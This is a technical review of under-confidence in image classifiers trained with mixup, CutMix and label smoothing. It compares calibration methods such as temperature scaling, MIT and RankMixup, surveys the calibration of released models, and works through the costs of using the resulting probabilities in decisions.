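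The effect is small, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, mixup was worse in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other, although these results aren't independent because they share test images and baselines.

Results from another group are less favorable to the claim. In *RankMixup*, Noh, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 50-layer ResNets with and without mixup as baselines for their own method. After temperature scaling, the networks trained with mixup had a higher ECE on CIFAR-10 (1.37% against 0.97%) but a lower one on CIFAR-100 (2.14% against 2.93%) and Tiny-ImageNet (1.92% against 3.18%).

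Rahaman and Thiery had already reported contrary evidence for small training sets in 2020. They applied pool-then-calibrate, which fits one temperature to the averaged predictions, to 30 networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They compared several mixing strengths with no mixup and found a clear benefit from combining mixup with temperature scaling. In another test, they scaled each network separately before averaging, and mixing strengths (α) from 0.2 to 1 then gave nearly the same results, as one would expect if α mainly changes the scale of the logits.

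Wang and colleagues used full training sets and single networks, so these experiments don't refute their findings. When 30 networks are averaged, disagreement among them can help separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones, so averaging may recover information that soft labels remove from each network. Mixup can also improve a network far more when it is trained on only 1,000 images. Before temperature scaling, mixup cut the cross-entropy of Rahaman and Thiery's single networks on test images from 1.51 to 1.03. Part of that gain came from better calibration, which temperature scaling could have provided without mixup, but accuracy also rose.

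Mixup's under-confidence is mostly harmless for users who have held-out images to fit a temperature. Strong mixing often leaves some extra calibration error that a single temperature can't remove, usually a fraction of a percentage point. Without correction, the error can exceed ten points.

### Recovering one-hot targets from two blends

Because temperature scaling is simple, a change to training is worthwhile only if it lowers the error that remains after scaling or removes the need for held-out images. It should also keep mixup's gain in accuracy. Wang and colleagues had found that versions of mixup with one-hot labels produced well-calibrated models but lost most of that gain, so they looked for a way to train on blended images without soft labels.

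Their method blends the same two pictures twice, in different proportions:

x̃₁ = λ₁xₐ + (1 − λ₁)x_b
x̃₂ = λ₂xₐ + (1 − λ₂)x_b

If the network's output changes linearly between the two pictures, its logits for the blends are mixtures of its logits for the originals, in the same proportions. That gives two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

ŷₐ = [(1 − λ₂)f(x̃₁) − (1 − λ₁)f(x̃₂)] / (λ₁ − λ₂)
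ŷ_b = [λ₁f(x̃₂) − λ₂f(x̃₁)] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Suppose xₐ is a cat picture and x_b is a dog picture, and they are blended twice, first with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and then with the weights swapped. If the logit for "cat" is 5 on the first blend and −1 on the second, the recovered logit is (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) / 0.6 = 7 for the cat picture and (−0.8 − 0.2 × 5) / 0.6 = −3 for the dog picture. Mixing 7 and −3 in the original proportions gives back 5 and −1.

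Wang and colleagues first used these equations at test time, on networks already trained with mixup. They blended each test picture with other pictures, recovered its logits, and averaged the results of 15 rounds. After temperature scaling, this lowered the ECE in 13 of 16 cases. But it multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. An ordinary ensemble of mixup networks was more accurate for the same number of predictions, and the test-time method was not consistently better calibrated than ensembles.

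Mixup inference in training (MIT) moves the calculation into training. The network processes both blends, the equations recover logits for the two original pictures, and the loss compares these logits with the original one-hot labels instead of a soft label.

Dividing by λ₁ − λ₂ can amplify errors. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, an error of 0.1 in the first blend's logit becomes an error of 0.55 in ŷₐ. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it becomes 0.13. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a version that requires the two weights to differ by more than one half. Compared with MIT without that limit, it had higher average accuracy on all four datasets but a slightly higher calibrated ECE on three of them.

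The version with the best accuracy also blends and separates activations inside the network, at every block of the ResNet. Averages over the four networks trained from scratch are:

| Dataset | Calibrated ECE: standard | Mixup, α = 1 | MIT | Accuracy: standard | Mixup, α = 1 | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.76% | 1.12% | 0.64% | 95.9% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.73% | 0.86% | 0.69% | 94.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
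| CIFAR-100 | 2.51% | 2.61% | 1.97% | 74.9% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.31% | 1.85% | 1.37% | 47.8% | 46.4% | 50.5% |

MIT was almost as accurate as mixup on the CIFAR datasets and more accurate on the other two. After temperature scaling, its ECE was lower than mixup's on every dataset and about equal to or lower than standard training's. The improvement over mixup was at most 0.64 points, which is as much as one could expect, since temperature scaling had already removed most of the error.

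The method has drawbacks. Each pair has to pass through the network as two blends, although the algebra takes almost no time. With a pretrained 152-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet, MIT had a calibrated ECE of 1.26%, against 2.74% for mixup, but its accuracy was 61.6%, below mixup's 63.0% and standard training's 62.4%. These results all include temperature scaling, so users still need held-out images. Returning to one-hot labels may well make the raw probabilities over-confident again.

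### Ranking the blends instead of labeling them

Noh and colleagues also drop the soft labels, so their network is not trained to give a 70/30 blend a confidence of exactly 0.7. It learns to classify from unmixed pictures with one-hot labels. The blends are used only to train it to be more confident on an unmixed picture than on a blend, and more confident on a blend with a dominant picture than on a nearly equal one.

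The simpler of their two losses compares one picture with one blend:

L = max(0, blend confidence − picture confidence + m)

The loss is zero once the picture's confidence exceeds the blend's by the margin m. The second loss ranks several blends at once, using a score from research on search engines. It sorts the confidences from highest to lowest, divides the confidence in position q by log₂(q + 1), and adds up the results. It then compares this sum with the same sum computed from the mixing weights, where the unmixed picture has a weight of 1. The main experiments used three blends per picture.

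The results for 50-layer ResNets with the second loss, before temperature scaling, are:

| Dataset | Accuracy: standard | Mixup | RankMixup | ECE: standard | Mixup | RankMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.8% | 78.5% | 77.1% | 13.6% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64.3% | 65.8% | 65.0% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 75.8% | 74.9% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

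RankMixup had the lowest ECE of the three on every dataset. After temperature scaling, it still had the lowest ECE on the three smaller datasets, at 0.57%, 1.49% and 1.49%. However, it lost about half of mixup's accuracy gain on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 it was less accurate than standard training. The extra blends also add computation.

It is harder to say whether RankMixup corrects under-confidence. Mixup had improved on standard training in all four rows, so the mixup networks may still have been somewhat over-confident. Noh and colleagues did find that their method worked best with fairly strong mixing (α = 2 on CIFAR-10 and α = 1 on Tiny-ImageNet), which they attribute to the fact that it does not use mixed labels.

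Ranking can itself cause under-confidence if the margin is too large. (The printed formula uses probabilities, which never differ by more than 1, so the margins of 1 to 5 in the experiments presumably apply to logits.) On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 1.0% with a margin of 2 and 13.1% with a margin of 5, and a separate measure of under-confidence also rose sharply. After temperature scaling, however, the network with the margin of 5 had an ECE of 0.48%, the lowest of the five margins tested, so in that case the severe under-confidence was an error of scale.

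### Mixing similar pictures more strongly

*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* keeps the soft labels but varies the mixing strength from pair to pair. It blends similar pictures strongly and keeps dissimilar ones close to their originals. To do this, it draws λ from a distribution whose parameter depends on the distance between the two pictures.

The justification is a lower bound on the probability of a noisy label, one that disagrees with the blend's true class:

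P(noisy label) ≥ min(λ, 1 − λ) · W / R

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the two classes, roughly the average distance the pictures of one class must be moved to turn them into pictures of the other. R is the largest distance between any two inputs. For a given pair of classes, the bound is five times as high for an equal blend as for a 90/10 blend. A higher lower bound doesn't prove that the true probability is higher, so the argument also needs experimental support.

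In one experiment with a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixing only pairs closer than the median distance in their batch gave better calibration than mixing only pairs farther apart. According to the paper, the full method improves accuracy and calibration and is much more efficient than competing methods. Unlike ordinary mixup, it requires a similarity for each pair.

Similar pictures are more likely to show the same class, and a blend within one class keeps its one-hot label. Mixing similar pairs strongly and other pairs weakly should therefore soften labels less than mixing all pairs strongly. Some of the benefit could come from this reduced softness, which a lower α would also provide, rather than only from avoiding noisy labels. A comparison with ordinary mixup at the same average softness would help to separate the two explanations.

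### Penalizing steep changes in the loss

Hu and colleagues leave the blends and labels alone and add a term to the loss:

average loss + ρ · (average of ‖∇ loss‖^q)^(1/q)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image, so the penalty is large when a small change in the pixels would change the loss a lot. The constant ρ sets the weight of the penalty, and q sets how strongly the examples with the largest gradients count. Training with this penalty approximates distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst average loss over all datasets within a certain distance of the training data.

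The penalty reduced the ECE on ordinary test pictures at every mixing strength they tried with an 18-layer ResNet:

| Mixing strength α | CIFAR-10, mixup | With penalty | CIFAR-100, mixup | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.4 | 11.4% | 2.9% | 12.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.6 | 11.3% | 4.1% | 12.8% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 14.7% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 8.3% |

Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1 point in all eight comparisons. The penalty also reduced the ECE of manifold mixup, from 17.4% to 10.1% on CIFAR-10 at α = 2.

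Strong mixing still left some under-confidence. At α = 1 on CIFAR-10, the network with the penalty had an ECE of 6.0% and an error rate of 4.0%, which means at least about 2 points of under-confidence. A small wide ResNet had an ECE of 12.1% and an error rate of 4.2%, which means at least 7.9 points.

It isn't obvious why a penalty on steepness should raise confidence that is too low. One possible explanation involves the gradient of cross-entropy, which contains the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. The penalty shrinks when that difference does, so it may push the network to match each blend's label more closely, including the nearly one-hot labels of almost clean blends. Hu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

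When they increased ρ fiftyfold at α = 1, the ECE on CIFAR-10 stayed between 5.8% and 7.5%, with no clear trend. Either the penalty already has its full effect at the smallest ρ they tried, or something else in the training procedure contributes to the improvement. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds and a still smaller ρ would help show which explanation is right.

The penalty requires extra computation for its gradient term. Hu and colleagues don't compare their networks with mixup after temperature scaling. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fitting a temperature gave mixup networks at α = 1 an average ECE of 0.86% on CIFAR-10, far below what the penalty achieved. The case for the penalty is therefore strongest when a user wants better raw probabilities and can't fit a temperature.

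### Pairing easy pictures with hard ones

*CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) uses mixup to reduce over-confidence in semi-supervised training, where only some of the pictures have labels. Methods such as FixMatch have the network label the remaining pictures and train on the labels it is most confident about. Over-confidence is especially harmful here because the network then learns from its own mistakes. On CIFAR-100, less than 65% of FixMatch's predictions with confidence above 0.9 were correct.

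CalibrateMix, by Rahman and colleagues, changes which pictures mixup combines. For each picture, it measures how far the label's logit exceeds the largest other logit, averaged over training. It calls pictures above the batch median easy and those below it hard. It then blends easy labeled pictures with hard unlabeled ones, and hard labeled pictures with easy unlabeled ones, so no blend contains two guessed labels. It picks each partner at random from the most dissimilar candidates, which is the opposite of the advice in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, but the two methods have different aims. CalibrateMix uses dissimilar pairs to lower the network's confidence on ambiguous pictures.

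With 25 labeled images per class on CIFAR-100, CalibrateMix reduced the ECE of FixMatch from 21.2% to 12.7% and its error rate from 29.9% to 28.3%. Random mixup achieved much of the same reduction in ECE, to 14.8%, and a lower error rate of 27.2%. With FlexMatch, a related method, random mixup had a lower ECE than CalibrateMix in the same setting, 26.7% compared with 28.2%.

Rahman and colleagues also trained networks with all the labels available. On CIFAR-100, CalibrateMix lowered the ECE from 6.8% to 4.7% and the error rate by half a percentage point. On ImageNet, it lowered the ECE from 6.6% to 5.8% but raised the error rate from 21.1% to 21.9%. The baseline in both cases was training without CalibrateMix, so these results don't show whether its careful pairing avoids the under-confidence of ordinary mixup.

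CalibrateMix can still make a classifier under-confident when combined with label smoothing. With SoftMatch, another semi-supervised method, and 400 labels per class on CIFAR-10, CalibrateMix had an ECE of 1.4%. Adding label smoothing raised the ECE to 6.5%, with a classification error rate of 4.4%. Over-confidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, so at least two points of the 6.5% came from under-confidence.

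## Under-confidence in publicly released image models

Many people download a trained image classifier instead of training one. Two common sources are torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch project, and timm, a collection started by Ross Wightman. Each set of weights comes from a recipe, the full list of training settings. Several recipes published since 2020 combine mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, so they soften the labels in more than one way.

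### What the recipes contain

PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the recipe behind torchvision's "V2" weights for ResNet-50 and three related networks. It applies either mixup or CutMix, chosen at random with equal probability, and adds label smoothing. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, offer three recipes called A1, A2 and A3, which run for 600, 300 and 100 epochs. They also list the settings of DeiT, a recipe best known for training transformers. These are the settings, with the accuracy that each recipe gives a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

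| Recipe | Label smoothing ε | Mixup α | CutMix α | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchvision V1 | none | none | none | cross-entropy | 76.1% |
| torchvision V2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | cross-entropy | 80.9% |
| DeiT | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | cross-entropy | 78.4% |
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | binary cross-entropy | 80.4% |
| A2 | none | 0.1 | 1 | binary cross-entropy | 79.8% |
| A3 | none | 0.1 | 1 | binary cross-entropy | 78.1% |

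Torchvision's EfficientNet-V2 models use the same smoothing and mixing settings as V2, according to Debian's copy of the training instructions. NVIDIA's ResNet-50 recipe uses label smoothing of 0.1 in every run and adds mixup only in the longest, which lasts 250 epochs.

Training labels can be much softer than a recipe's mixup strength, α, suggests. The V2 recipe uses α = 0.2, but it also includes CutMix and label smoothing. The dominant picture's share averages 0.90 with mixup at that strength and about 0.72 with CutMix, or 0.81 when the two alternate equally. Label smoothing then reduces this by a tenth, so the dominant picture's class gets about 0.73 on average. Mixup alone at α = 1 gives 0.75, and that strength often made CIFAR networks under-confident. For DeiT, the same calculation gives about 0.67 if it also alternates equally between the two methods. The average label does not reliably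 predict confidence on clean pictures, however.

The calculation doesn't apply to A1, A2 and A3, because binary cross-entropy treats each of the 1,000 classes as a separate yes-or-no question. Wightman and colleagues set the target to 1 for both classes in a blend, or slightly less with label smoothing, whatever their shares. They reason that a person could probably recognize both. Changing back to targets that add up to 1 lowered A2's accuracy from 79.85% to 79.57%.

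This loss also allows confidence to be computed in two ways. Training fits a separate probability for each class, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the class's logit, but users often apply softmax to the same logits. Suppose the separate probabilities are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.004 for each of the other 999 classes. The odds for "cat" are 4 to 1, and the odds for the other classes also add up to about 4, so softmax gives "cat" a confidence of only about 0.5. A network whose separate probabilities are well calibrated could therefore be under-confident when softmax is used.

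### The same network under an old and a new recipe

Torchvision still offers both sets of ResNet-50 weights. PyTorch's documentation lists their accuracies, 76.130% for V1 and 80.858% for V2, but not their mean confidence or ECE. The training article doesn't report calibration either, so we can't tell from these sources whether V1 or V2 is over-confident or under-confident.

V2 is probably less over-confident than V1. Its accuracy is 4.7 points higher, so its mean confidence would have to be more than 4.7 points higher for it to be more over-confident, which is unlikely with such soft labels. Finding out whether V2 is under-confident requires comparing its confidence with its accuracy on labeled pictures.

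Label smoothing, mixup and CutMix were also a small part of the change. In PyTorch's breakdown, they added 0.32, 0.12 and 0.28 points of accuracy respectively, or about 0.7 of the total gain of 4.7 points. Longer training added 1.8. PyTorch describes the breakdown as an oversimplified account of how the recipe came about, and warns that the gain from longer training depended on the other changes.

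A comparison that does include confidence is possible for the vision transformer (ViT) and DeiT, which Wightman and colleagues describe as essentially the same architecture. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) tested 13 released models on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. For four of them, it gives the share of classes that were under-confident and over-confident, and the average error in each group. Since ImageNet's validation classes are equally common, these figures are enough to estimate mean confidence for the whole model:

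| Model | Accuracy | Estimated mean confidence | Accuracy minus confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 83.3% | 85% | −1.8 points | 2.2% |
| DeiT | 81.3% | 75% | +6.4 points | 6.4% |
| Swin | 84.4% | 76% | +8.6 points | 8.7% |
| ConvMixer | 79.3% | 63% | +16.4 points | 17.4% |

DeiT is two percentage points less accurate than ViT, but its mean confidence is about ten points lower. DeiT's expected calibration error (ECE) equals the gap between its accuracy and its mean confidence, so it is under-confident at nearly every level of confidence. ViT is slightly over-confident.

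The recipes differ in more than mixing, though. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) lists the settings of both. The original ViT recipe used no mixup or CutMix, but it included pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. DeiT used both kinds of mixing and no such pretraining. According to this list, both used label smoothing of 0.1, which would make smoothing an unlikely explanation for the difference. However, *Two Sides of Miscalibration* doesn't say which ViT weights it tested, and several ViT training recipes exist.

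### How common under-confidence is

Findings on whether released image models are under-confident have varied with the models tested. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models from 16 families and found that most were slightly over-confident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The clear exception was EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was under-confident and needed a temperature below 1 to correct it.

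In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, nine of the 13 models were under-confident overall. Besides DeiT, Swin and ConvMixer, they were EfficientNet, with an ECE of 14.5%, and CoaT, BEiT, CrossViT, CaiT and ConvNeXt, with ECEs between 3.6% and 7.6%. The four over-confident models were ViT and three older convolutional designs (ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16).

Hekler and colleagues (2025) tested six models from timm on about 45,000 ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were under-confident, while the older ResNet, ViT and Swin tended to be over-confident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the pictures correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%, while ViT classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for ViT, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error came from the overall scale of its logits, as in mixup networks on small benchmarks.

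Galil and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys, covering 523 ImageNet classifiers from torchvision and timm, but it is the least informative about the direction of calibration error because its comparisons use unsigned ECE. They also fitted a temperature to each model on 5,000 images. Some temperatures were below 1, but the paper shows them only as points on a plot and doesn't sort the models by direction of error. ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or size across all the models, but within a single family the correlation was often strong, whether positive or negative.

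These counts can't be combined into a rate for released models in general, because each study chose its own models and favored well-known designs. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) points out that conclusions about "modern" networks are hard to compare because architectures, optimizers and benchmarks have changed over time.

One model name can cover several sets of weights. The ConvNeXt in *Two Sides of Miscalibration* had an accuracy of 83.5% and an ECE of 3.6%, while the one Hekler and colleagues tested had 86.2% and 9.4%. The two studies also put different versions of Swin on opposite sides of the diagonal. According to Wightman and colleagues, timm includes both original weights and weights from newer training procedures. Hekler and colleagues say their ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet but don't name the training recipe, so it belongs in the older group by architecture but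 not necessarily by training.

### An error that shrinks on harder pictures

Hekler and colleagues tested their models on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, covering 19 kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The older models' ECE rose with severity, as earlier studies had found, but the ECE of the three under-confident models fell. These models made more mistakes as severity increased, which brought their accuracy closer to their low confidence.

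The pattern also appeared on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 pictures collected in the same way as the original. ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the three newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. Minderer and colleagues saw the same improvement under corruption in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. They caution that such models aren't better calibrated in general, because their low confidence happens to match their accuracy at a particular level of corruption. After temperature scaling on clean pictures, the improvement disappeared and ECE again rose with the severity of the corruption.

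When a paper reports only unsigned errors, an ECE that falls on harder pictures therefore suggests under-confidence. It doesn't identify the cause, since any source of low confidence would produce the same fall.

### Rival causes

Label smoothing is the best-supported alternative to mixup as an explanation for under-confidence. Of the model families in their study, Minderer and colleagues identify only EfficientNet-NoisyStudent as trained with label smoothing. When they trained EfficientNet-B4 networks on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing, more smoothing lowered confidence, and ResNets behaved similarly. Before temperature scaling, the best-calibrated networks had some smoothing, and the best amount depended on how corrupted the test images were. After scaling, the networks without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption.

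This controlled experiment at ImageNet scale shows that smoothing can lower a model's confidence even without mixup. It doesn't measure how much smoothing contributes when a recipe also mixes labels. On CIFAR-100, Chun and colleagues found that adding smoothing to mixup nearly doubled the ECE, so the two effects can add to each other.

Under-confidence can also come from adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) fitted temperatures to a range of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Models with standard training, or adversarial training against small alterations, generally needed temperatures above 1, while the most robust models needed temperatures below 1.

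The evidence on pretraining is weaker. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a ResNet-based family, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest model had an ECE between 1.8% and 1.9% in all three cases. But temperature scaling removes most of any general under-confidence, so pretraining could still affect whether the unscaled model is over- or under-confident.

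Galil and colleagues compared eight pairs of models from DeiT3, a successor to DeiT, and found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved ECE by only 0.01. They describe the models in each pair as identical apart from pretraining, but their table of settings lists other differences. It gives mixup at 0.8, no label smoothing and binary cross-entropy for the models without pretraining, and no mixup, label smoothing of 0.1 and ordinary cross-entropy for the pretrained ones. If the table is right, the small difference in ECE is the net effect of at least four changes, some of which may have offset others.

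Architecture is even harder to separate from training. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was a major determinant of calibration, because model size and pretraining didn't explain the differences between families. Results from Hekler and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible instead. When they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on pictures of skin lesions, the two models lost their unusual behavior under corruption, and ECE again rose along with the error rate, even though only the final layer of each architecture had changed.

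### Ingredients that change together

Galil and colleagues' table lists seven training recipes for released ViT models. Three produced models that were outstanding both in calibration and in ranking right answers above wrong ones. None of these three used CutMix, and only one used mixup, in varying amounts. The other four all used CutMix at α = 1, and three of them also used mixup, at 0.2 or 0.8.

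Galil and colleagues consider advanced augmentation an unlikely explanation, because two of the successful recipes did not use it. This is a good argument against crediting augmentation for the success of those recipes, but mixing may still have made the other four worse, which would be fully consistent with the table.

But the table fits other explanations just as well. All three successful recipes used dropout and batches of 4,096 images, while the other four used no dropout and batches of 2,048 or fewer. Because three ingredients always change together across the seven recipes, their effects can't be separated, even by adding more models from the same recipes. The comparison also uses unsigned ECE, so the four weaker recipes may not all have erred in the same direction.

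Hekler and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and say that separating the causes would require training models at large scale while changing one factor at a time. They describe each model's architecture and pretraining but not its mixing or smoothing settings, so readers can't match their results to a mixing strength.

PyTorch's breakdown of its V2 recipe adds label smoothing, then mixup, then CutMix to an otherwise fixed ResNet-50 recipe, and usually reports the best of three runs at each step. Recording mean confidence alongside accuracy would have shown how far each technique moved the network toward under-confidence, at least when added in that order.

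## What under-confidence means for using the probabilities

Under-confidence does no harm when only the predicted class is used, since that class is the same at a confidence of 0.7 as at 0.95. It matters when a decision depends on the probability, for example when a person checks every low-confidence prediction.

### The cost of a threshold

Suppose a user of the invented under-confident network wants to accept an answer automatically if it is at least 90% likely to be right, and sends every other image to a human reviewer. The user could take the confidences at face value, or could look up each group's accuracy on the reliability diagram:

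| Rule for accepting | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence above 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Group's measured accuracy at least 0.9 | 750 | 722 | 28 | 250 |

The groups with mean confidences of 0.75 and 0.85 were right 93% and 98% of the time, so both meet the user's standard, but the first rule rejects them. That adds 650 reviews, which catch 28 mistakes, or one for every 23 images.

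Whether those reviews are worthwhile depends on the costs. If a review costs r and an accepted mistake costs m, then accepting an answer that is right with probability p costs m(1 − p) on average. Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when

p > 1 − r/m

A standard of 90% therefore suits a user who considers one mistake as bad as ten reviews. If each review counts as 1 unit of loss, the total loss is 900 units under the first rule and 250 + 28 × 10 = 530 under the second. The first rule would be better only if a mistake were worse than about 23 reviews, and the formula would then put the standard at 96%.

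### Why under-confidence is not simply the safe error

The answers this user accepts are at least right more often than required, which over-confidence does not guarantee. With the invented over-confident network, a user who accepts answers with confidence above 0.8 gets 450 of them, of which only 342 (76%) are right.

Under-confidence is safe only if low confidence leads to the cautious action. For example, a car might brake automatically when its network gives an obstacle a probability above 0.9. If the network assigns 0.75 to scenes that contain an obstacle 93% of the time, the car doesn't brake, even though the actual frequency is above the threshold.

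A classifier that gives one class too little probability gives the others too much in total. Suppose a network screens patients for a disease and assigns "healthy" a probability of 0.85 in a group where 98% are healthy. It then assigns "diseased" 0.15, when the true rate is 0.02. If a follow-up test costs 1 unit and a missed case costs 20, the expected cost of skipping the test appears to be 3 units per patient (20 × 0.15) but is actually 0.4 (20 × 0.02). A clinic using the network's probabilities would test the whole group at 1 unit each, more than twice the expected cost of not testing.

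Under-confidence also makes estimates of total mistakes too high. The invented network's confidences over its 1,000 images add up to 770, which implies 770 right answers and 230 mistakes. It made 85 mistakes, so a manager who used the confidences to plan staffing for corrections would hire almost three times as many people as necessary.

### Calibration and ranking

A user can avoid most of this by lowering the threshold, without changing the network. For the invented network, a raw confidence of 0.72 corresponds to 0.90 after temperature scaling, so accepting every image above 0.72 gives the same 750 images. The user needs labeled images to find that threshold but doesn't need to correct the confidences.

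The limit for the user is then the classifier's ranking, meaning how consistently it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers study this as selective classification and failure prediction. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the ranking is good, also lowers selective risk.

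The AUROC is a common summary of ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 100%, and a random ranking is expected to have 50%. The two invented networks have the same ECE of 0.145, but the AUROC is 79% for the under-confident network and 67% for the over-confident one.

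Good ranking doesn't require good calibration. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raising the true probabilities to the power 1,000. The results are absurd as probabilities but rank the answers perfectly. The calibrated classifier that labels every image "cat" with confidence 0.1 can't separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives them all the same confidence.

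Temperature scaling has little effect on how pictures rank by confidence. With two classes it can't change the order at all. With more classes it can, because confidence also depends on how many rivals the winning class has. For example, a picture with one serious rival at a margin of 1 has a confidence of 0.73, and a picture with nine rivals, each at a margin of 3, has a confidence of 0.69. At T = 0.5 these become 0.88 and 0.98, so the order reverses. In practice such reversals don't seem to help much. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that a temperature fitted on held-out images made failure prediction slightly worse, and that even the best temperature for the test images gave a negligible improvement.

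### Whether mixup worsens the ranking

Zhu and colleagues also trained four kinds of network with and without mixup, three times each. On CIFAR-10, mixup improved calibration, lowering the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 4.1% to 3.0% and that of a DenseNet from 3.0% to 1.4%. The ranking got worse:

| Network, CIFAR-10 | AUROC: standard | Mixup | Label smoothing | Wrong answers accepted: standard | Mixup |
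|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.8% | 86.9% | 81.9% | 45.0% | 41.2% |
| Wide ResNet | 93.2% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| DenseNet | 92.9% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 42.3% | 37.6% |

The last two columns give the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold is loose enough to accept 95% of the right ones. Mixup did slightly better on this measure for all four networks, though some of the differences are within the variation between runs. Mixup must therefore harm the AUROC mainly at stricter thresholds. The selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage also supports this. For the ResNet-110, it rose from 0.99% to 1.51% even though mixup reduced the total number of mistakes.

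On CIFAR-100 the harm was much smaller. Mixup lowered the AUROC by 1.0 point for the ResNet-110 and by 0.2 to 0.3 points for the wide ResNet and the DenseNet. The average selective risk fell for three of the four networks, because higher accuracy outweighed any loss in ranking. A user who wants to accept only the most confident answers should therefore test a mixup network first, but has no reason to assume it will do badly.

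Zhu and colleagues say the loss occurs because methods such as mixup push all confidences down, which erases information about which pictures are hard. They also report that mixup raised the ECE computed on correctly classified pictures alone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy on those pictures is 1 by definition. The ECE is therefore 1 minus their mean confidence, and even a perfectly calibrated network would have a positive ECE on them.

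Training can improve both calibration and ranking. Zhu and colleagues combined two techniques that favor solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. One averages the weights from many points in training, and the other trains the network to do well even after a small, harmful change to its weights. The combination raised the AUROC of the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 to 93.8% and cut its ECE to 0.5%, without soft labels.

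### What label smoothing suggests about the cause

Xia and colleagues offer a more exact explanation for label smoothing. It starts from the gradient of cross-entropy, the predicted probability minus the label. Let π be the true probability that the network's answer to a given picture is right. Standard labels for the predicted class then average π, and smoothed labels average (1 − ε)π + ε/K. Smoothing therefore adds a downward push on the largest logit of

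ε(π − 1/K)

With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push toward lower confidence is 0.099 for an answer that is 99% likely to be right and 0.060 for one that is 60% likely to be right. If two answers have equal confidence, the one more likely to be right loses more of it. Over training, this leaves right answers with less confidence relative to wrong ones than one-hot labels would.

The experiments varied only the amount of smoothing, using a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet and a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the user accepts nearly all predictions, but increased it at stricter thresholds, and more smoothing increased it further. To reach a selective risk of 1% on ImageNet, every network trained with smoothing had to reject almost all the images.

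Mixup showed the same pattern in the CIFAR-10 results, helping slightly at a loose threshold and hurting at strict ones. The mechanism may be partly the same, since mixup's labels are equivalent on average to smoothed ones. But blended pictures partly reveal how soft their labels are, which could explain why mixup harmed the AUROC less than label smoothing did in all four networks. Xia and colleagues left mixup and CutMix out of their experiments because both alter the labels, and they recommend studying mixup separately.

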